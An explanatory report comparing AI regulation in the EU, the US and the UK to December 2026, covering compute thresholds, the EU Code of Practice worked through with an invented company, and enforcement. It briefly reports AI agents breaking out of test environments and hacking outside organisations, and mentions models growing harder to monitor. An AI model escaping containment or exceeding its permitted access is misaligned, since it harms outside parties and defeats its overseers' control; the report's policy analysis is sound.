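# AI regulation in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom: binding duties, self-governance and sector-led oversight

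## What the three regimes regulate, and whom they cover

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and company commitments that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom share many worries about the technology but regulate it quite differently. The EU has a single statute, the AI Act, which companies in all 27 member states must follow or face fines. In the US, Congress has passed no general AI law, so the federal government relies mostly on companies' promises, and a few states, including California and New York, have passed their own laws. The UK has no AI statute. Its existing regulators apply the laws they already had, and a government institute tests the most advanced models.

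### The model and its use

A legislature can regulate an AI model or how people use it. The model is the trained software, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Suppose an employer screens job applications with software that a vendor built on another company's language model. Rules on the model bind the company that trained it, whatever its customers do with it. Rules on use bind the vendor and the employer, and would bind them equally if the product relied on something much simpler than a language model.

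The EU's AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and the models themselves. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts its heaviest requirements on *high-risk systems*, which are AI systems used in an area the Act lists or as a safety part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Act also covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. It adds duties for those with *systemic risk*, its term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, such as loss of control or aid to cyberattacks.

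The Act also divides companies by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and a *deployer* uses a system in its own work. In the hiring example, the employer is a deployer, and the company that developed the CV-sorting product and the company that developed the model underneath it are both providers. The scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, cover providers wherever they are based, so an American company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

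California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, regulates only models and applies to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the largest and most capable ones. British law applies almost entirely to how AI is used. For example, an employer whose CV-sorting software marked down older applicants could face a claim under the Equality Act 2010, one of many general statutes that IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) lists as relevant to AI.

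The same distinction has become a point of negotiation in Washington. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would for three years preempt (override) state laws on how companies develop models, but leave alone state laws on how people use them.

There is a decent case for regulating the uses of AI and for regulating its developers. Harm usually happens in a particular setting, and a medicines regulator or an employment tribunal knows its setting far better than a general AI authority would. But helping someone make a biological weapon falls within no sector, and the person misusing the model will not follow rules on its use. The developer is often the only party with both the knowledge and the access to act against such dangers in advance.

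### Before release, after release, after harm

Rules also differ in when they apply, with some duties applying before release and others after. Before a high-risk system is sold, the EU requires a *conformity assessment*, in which the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Duties after release include *post-market monitoring*, the planned collection and review of data on how a system or model behaves in use, and reporting *serious incidents*, events that cause or threaten grave harm. Each regime defines serious incidents differently.

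Liability law lets an injured person sue after the harm. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful, without the law prescribing steps in advance. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, meaning that the claimant need not prove negligence, though IAPP expects complex questions about how such rules fit AI. Under liability, officials don't have to predict what will go wrong, but somebody has to be hurt first, show what caused the injury, and find a defendant who can pay. Liability is therefore poorly suited to a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company responsible.

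Fines are separate from damages, and a regulator can fine a company for skipping a required step even if nobody was harmed. California's law works this way, and missing a reporting deadline can itself be a violation, according to the full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

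None of the three regimes requires developers of general-purpose models to get a government licence before release. The regimes differ in what developers must do themselves and who can find out whether they have done it.

Whatever the legal form, keeping a powerful model safe involves four tasks:

- **Assessing risk.** The developer works out what the model could do in the wrong hands, or outside anyone's control, and how much danger is too much. Most large developers set this out in a *safety framework*, a written policy on which dangers they test for, at what level they act and what they then do.
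- **Disclosing it.** The developer tells the public, or at least a regulator, what it found.
- **Monitoring after release.** Somebody watches how the model behaves in use and reports what goes wrong.
- **Outside checking.** Somebody other than the developer tests the model or verifies the developer's account of it.

The regimes differ most on outside checking. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models with the developer's agreement. California requires its largest developers to describe how they use third-party evaluators and to what extent, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. *Self-governance* means that companies set, follow and check their own safety rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

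### How the regimes came to differ

The UK moved first and chose not to legislate. Its white paper of March 2023, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, proposed five non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply, with no new regulator or statute. According to IAPP, the prevailing view among British policymakers since 2018 had been that blanket AI regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. In November 2023 the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up the testing institute, then named the AI Safety Institute. Three months later the government indicated that legislation was likely eventually, but only once ministers were "confident that it is the right thing to do".

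In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the US federal government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, and applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without one. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

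The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when concerns were mostly about uses of AI such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, midway through the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act became law in mid-2024. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers a year later.

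The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers split it from a larger package and hurried it through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The late addition to the Act is therefore in force before most of what the Commission first proposed.

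In the US, state laws filled the gap left by the revoked order. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and California enacted SB 53 that September. In December, President Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state rules, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 brought the New York law into line with California's, effective 1 January 2027. At the federal level, the president and six companies signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026.

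### One model, three answers

A law aimed at the most capable models needs some test for which models those are. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so legislators have used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which a company can estimate while still planning. The standard approximation, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it, is:

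training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more operations to work out how to correct the model. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those parameters count.

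Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 405 billion parameters and a training set of 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta reports the same figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the systemic-risk class. Llama used nearly four times that amount. In California, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Llama used 38% of that. Meta easily passes the state's separate revenue test of $500 million a year, which identifies the "large" frontier developers with the fullest duties, but revenue alone does not bring a model under the law. The UK has no compute threshold, so the figure has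 no legal consequence there. A model of Llama's size would cross the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

The formula gives a minimum, because both laws also count compute used for later training, such as fine-tuning. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also count compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing is excluded. Llama's additional compute would have had to be more than one and a half times that of its original training run to reach California's threshold.

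The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, will normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. *ÜberWeb* estimates that the small model Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴. Its provider would therefore have the basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, but the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider of Llama-3.2-1B would probably have none of these duties, because the estimate for that model is 5.4 × 10²², which is below the threshold.

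In the EU, a provider whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue in the notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk because it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of Llama and other models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

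These escape routes matter because compute is a crude proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In mid-2024 Meta could describe Llama as comparable to the leading models; by December 2026 it is far behind them but still above the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though the Act requires it to do so when necessary. The July amendments did not change the threshold.

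California's higher threshold exempts more companies, but models below it are not covered by the frontier rules, however capable they are. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

### Where things stand in December 2026

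Maximum fines are far higher in the European Union than in California. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a general-purpose model provider can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in sales would risk a fine of €3 billion. For banned practices, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take a great many to approach the European maximum.

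In Europe, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most other systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services will take on supervision there when the state's law takes effect in January.

| Regime | Legal force | Supervisor | Maximum penalty |
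|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: high-risk systems | Enacted; main duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) |
| US: federal | Voluntary commitments | None; CAISI tests by agreement | None for breaking a commitment |
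| US: California | Binding | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| UK | No AI statute; general law applies | Existing regulators; AISI tests by agreement | None specific to AI |

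## The European position: legal duties for the most capable models

The European case for binding rules starts with competition between developers. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. If the rival's model then helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The European Commission has warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If every company that sells in Europe has to do the same tests, doing them no longer puts a careful company at a disadvantage there.

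Supporters also argue that rules create trust. The Act gives people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology", according to the press release reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A hospital can't inspect a language model for itself, and it can't judge other developers by the promises of the more careful ones. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

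The members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act argued that a very widely used model could do large-scale damage by helping to manipulate elections, discriminating or restricting access to information. They argued that its provider must assess those dangers too.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's duties. It adds the precautionary argument that uncertainty is a reason for care where the science does not yet allow a full assessment of a danger.

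The argument from competition is plausible, but the incidents officials cite most often support it only weakly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The companies were testing the models at the time, so a rule that only required more testing before release would have helped much less than better containment.

### What every provider must do

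Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including those whose models are far below the systemic-risk threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation of the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

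The technical documentation describes how the provider designed, trained and tested the model, including the computing power and energy used. The provider keeps it up to date and gives it to the AI Office on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

The information for downstream companies is meant to help them meet their own legal duties. The vendor from the previous section, which built CV-sorting software on another company's model, will have duties as the provider of a high-risk system, and it can't meet them if it doesn't know what the model does badly. The developer therefore has to explain the model's capabilities and limits to the vendor, though it can protect its trade secrets.

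The Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes an exception for models released under a free and open-source licence whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public. Their providers do not have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream firms, since much of that information is already available. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

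The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that the public is sure to see, and compliance has been poor. Many developers had published only sketchy information or none at all by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The duty had by then applied to new models for a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. This is decent evidence that a legal duty needs a penalty behind it to change behaviour.

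### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. A model that helps thousands of unskilled people write working malware would probably qualify, while a chatbot that gives one user bad legal advice would not.

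Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use, and must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, it must secure the model and the computers that store it against attack, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

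These duties are deliberately broad. The Act does not specify how many tests a developer should run, how skilled the testers have to be or how much risk is too much. Legislators had good reason for this, since test methods from 2023 would be nearly useless on the models of 2026. But neither a company nor a regulator can tell from Article 55 alone whether the company has done enough. The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap.

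### One model through the Code

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. It turns Article 55 into a sequence of steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a company named Halden plans a model, Halden-4, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. (The company and all its figures are invented.) Using the approximation from the previous section:

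6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is twelve times the European threshold, so Halden notifies the Commission.

Halden's safety framework lists the dangers, capability levels and safeguards, who in the company decides, and when Halden expects its models to reach the next level. Under the Code, Halden must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before release. The AI Office gets a copy.

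**Identifying risks.** Halden must always assess four dangers that the Code names:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the model;
- cyber offence, such as help with breaking into computer networks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of the model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

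Halden must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. An earlier draft of the Code made assessing some of these optional, and Parliament's negotiators objected strongly. Under the compromise in the final text, the company must look for such risks but has some freedom to conclude that its model doesn't pose them. For each risk it identifies, Halden writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

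**Analysing the risks.** Halden reads the published research, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. To test cyber offence, it has Halden-4 attack 20 simulated company networks, and the model takes full control of six. The Code expects testers to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Halden therefore tests a version that has not been trained to refuse and gives it good hacking tools, because a weaker test would make the model look safer than it is.

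**Acceptance criteria.** The framework already sorts cyber capability into levels. At level 2, a model can take over a small company's network without human help, and at level 3 it can do the same to a well-defended bank. Six successes out of 20 put Halden-4 at level 2. Under Halden's own rule, it may sell a level 2 model only if safeguards block at least 98% of attempts to get help with an attack. The Code requires measurable levels and a safety margin, but Halden chose the 98% figure.

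**Mitigation.** Halden trains the model to refuse, filters users' prompts and the model's answers, and restricts the model's strongest cyber functions to security firms it has vetted. It then pays testers to get around these safeguards. They succeed in 12 out of 100 attempts, six times the limit.

**Whether to proceed.** Halden cannot release the model yet. Signatories to the Code commit to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they commit to restrict the model, withhold it, or improve the safeguards and assess it again. Halden improves its filters, and the testers now succeed once in 100 attempts. That is too few attempts to show that the true success rate is within Halden's 2% limit, because the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 5.4%. Halden then pays for 1,000 attempts, of which ten succeed. The observed rate is still 1%, but the interval now ends at about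 1.8%, so Halden can release the model.

That arithmetic assumes real attackers resemble the testers. If someone finds a trick that works every time and posts it online, the 1% means very little. This is one reason the Code also requires monitoring after release.

Halden sends the AI Office a model report by the day it releases Halden-4, and does not have to wait for an answer before the release. A company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more working days if it provides an interim report. The model report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why Halden considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. Halden generally updates the report at least every six months while Halden-4 remains among its most capable models.

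The same process covers theft of the model. Halden has to state which attackers, including any among its own staff, its security is designed to stop, and protect the model accordingly.

The AI Office can use this record to ask why Halden used 20 networks and not 200, or whether the testers had enough time. But a competitor could have set its limit at 90%, passed easily and submitted an equally tidy report. The AI Office would then have to argue that 90% was inadequate, although neither the Act nor the Code specifies a figure.

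### Who signed, and what refusal means

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. Microsoft and IBM also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025.

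Meta refused to sign the Code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. The complaint has some merit, since the Act never mentions six-monthly updates or two-week deadlines for a safety framework. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it's hard to see how a company could do so seriously without setting some limits, testing against them and writing down the result.

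A company that does not sign the Code still has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as a signatory, and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. As Christoph notes, the Commission also tells them in the guidelines to expect more information requests and to provide more detail, while it places more trust in signatories. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

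Signing a code of practice doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act either. Providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a formal standard, but only a standard will bring a legal presumption that a company following it complies. For now, a signatory that takes every step in the code but does so badly could still breach Article 55.

### What the Commission can do

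Before August 2026, the Commission could ask developers for access to their models but could not require it. Earlier in the year it wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its models while Anthropic remained under pressure over Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology policy, said that from August information requests and, where necessary, model access "will become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

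The powers that began on 2 August come in four articles of the Act, and Christoph describes them as an escalating sequence.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, such as test results or the report on a particular model. The company must answer completely and accurately.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents leave questions open, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access the Commission can demand. This access can include the source code, the *weights* (the model's learned parameters), the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for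 every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. In extreme cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can discuss the problem with the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

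Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds are breaching the provider's duties, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or disregarding an order under Article 93. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The maximum percentage is higher for breaches of EU data protection law (4%) and of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms (6%). The Commission itself fines model providers under the AI Act, whereas data protection fines come from national authorities, some of which have been slow and short of staff.

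Before the Commission can fine a company, it must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company can see the evidence against it, partly through outside lawyers and experts who must keep the confidential parts to themselves. The Commission has up to five years after the conduct ended to impose a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a provisional finding, even before it opens proceedings.

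The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a company meets its duties, and will use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a rough guide to the likely pace. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms and later pursued TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

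### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions were about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored its earlier informal questions.

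Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

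These are sensible questions about the parts of a safety framework that companies are most likely to write down but not follow. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a further request if a company does not reply, and a company that ignores that request risks a fine.

The Commission next turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

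Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission can act against either company, Constantin reports. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

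The text partly supports each side. Article 55 lists a model's development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess. It also requires evaluations, which would have little point if they could only begin after release. If the exemption covered everything before a model goes on sale, much of Article 55 would have no effect. But the Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market, and a company can reasonably say that it is not the provider of a prototype it never sold. The Commission's argument therefore looks stronger for models that the companies later released than for those they did not.

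Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That may be too confident, because if the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU's main law on advanced AI would not cover a dangerous experiment inside a company until the company had a product to sell.

### Checking what companies declare

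Even where the law is clear, critics warn, in Uuk's summary, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this concern in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They support the Act and want the EU to enforce it fully, and to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests.

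The Halden example supports them. Halden calculated its own training compute, designed the 20 networks, hired the testers, counted their successes and chose the 98% limit. At nearly every step, it could have made the model look safer without writing anything false, for instance by giving the testers two days instead of two months. An official reading the report would struggle to notice.

In September, before the letter appeared, Regnier set out the Commission's general position, telling reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On this view, the declarations are only a starting point, because the Commission can check them whenever it has doubts.

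This answer is partly right. A company that misleads the AI Office risks a fine, which is more than a company risks by exaggerating in a voluntary safety report. Most tax systems also start from what people declare, and they work tolerably well because tax authorities receive information from employers and banks and audit a share of returns. If the AI Office rarely checks, even a large fine will deter companies much less. Suppose a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught and expects the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover. The expected cost is 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's sales. Releasing a major model a month early could easily be worth more. An order to withdraw the model would hurt the company far more than the fine, but it also depends on somebody finding the problem.

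The Commission can verify some declarations more easily than others. It can compare a compute figure with records of how many chips the company used and for how long. With access to the weights and enough skilled people, it can repeat a company's tests or run harder ones. It also has sources besides the company. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for companies that build on a provider's model. An employee could report, for example, that the testers had only two days.

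The choice of limit is harder to check because it is a judgment. Whether 98% is good enough depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, how much damage each success would do and how much of that damage Europeans should have to accept. Developers currently decide this for themselves. The AI Office could narrow the differences between their limits without new powers, by comparing the reports it receives and challenging the most lenient company.

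## European rules for high-risk uses, and monitoring after release

The Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on a system's intended use, regardless of how capable its underlying model is. The same language model could draft greeting cards in one product and rank job applicants in another, and only the second product would be high-risk. The vendor of that product has most of the duties, even if a much larger company trained the model.

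Regulating AI by use makes testing easier. Nobody can test a language model for everything people might do with it, but a vendor can measure how often its hiring software rejects qualified accountants. The drawback is that the law needs a list of risky uses, and somebody has to decide whether a given product falls under it.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first is for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The second route is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement,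 migration, and justice and elections.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. But an employer that buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, so the employer becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

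A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts every CV to the same layout would probably qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating things like a person's reliability or performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants is almost certainly high-risk.

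Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for this exemption. They must write down their reasons before sale, and a national authority can ask to see them. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) were still open for comment in May.

### What the provider does before sale

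**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove what risks it can through design, add safeguards against the rest, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the vendor of a hiring system is not responsible for every problem in an employer's recruitment.

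The provider must define measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. This stops the provider from seeing the results first and then choosing thresholds that its product meets. As with the Code of Practice, though, the provider sets the thresholds itself, and the Act sets no limit on, for example, how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject.

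**Data and documentation.** The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for bias, which can require information that data protection law normally bars it from using, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act allows this if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and the provider restricts access to the information and deletes it afterwards. The technical documentation must show how the system meets each requirement. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

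The provider must design a high-risk system for human oversight, so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it. The deployer must then assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Authority may be the hardest to provide, because a recruiter who has to approve 400 rejections in a morning can overrule the software in theory but is unlikely to do so often.

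### Who checks the provider's work

Many people assume that an independent auditor inspects every high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does its own conformity assessment and no outside body takes part. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the July amendments give the following division:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
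|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official European standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards do not exist or the provider applies only part of them | An outside body |
| The other seven listed areas, including hiring, credit, exams and policing | The provider alone |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body |

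The outside bodies are called *notified bodies*. They are testing and certification organisations that a national authority has approved, and they must be independent of the companies they assess (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service). A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and monitors the provider afterwards. A public authority does this instead for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

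Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how a provider assesses itself. The provider verifies its own quality management, compares its documentation with the AI Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. A careless provider could do all of this badly and still conclude that it complies.

A practical argument for self-assessment is that checking every hiring, credit and exam-scoring product externally would require far more qualified auditors than Europe has, and products would have to wait for them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For now, the public's protection against a bad hiring tool depends mostly on monitoring after it is sold.

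The last step before sale is registration in an EU database. Public authorities may not use a listed high-risk system that is not registered. Providers that consider their systems exempt must register too. Journalists can therefore see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but not why, because the Omnibus removed the short summary of reasons from the entry.

### Monitoring after release

Before sale, providers test a system on the data they have at the time. Applicants and jobs change afterwards, and the language model underlying the product may change too. Article 72 therefore requires every provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use.

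The provider must write a monitoring plan before the first sale, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must then "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance, from deployers or other sources. The data must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

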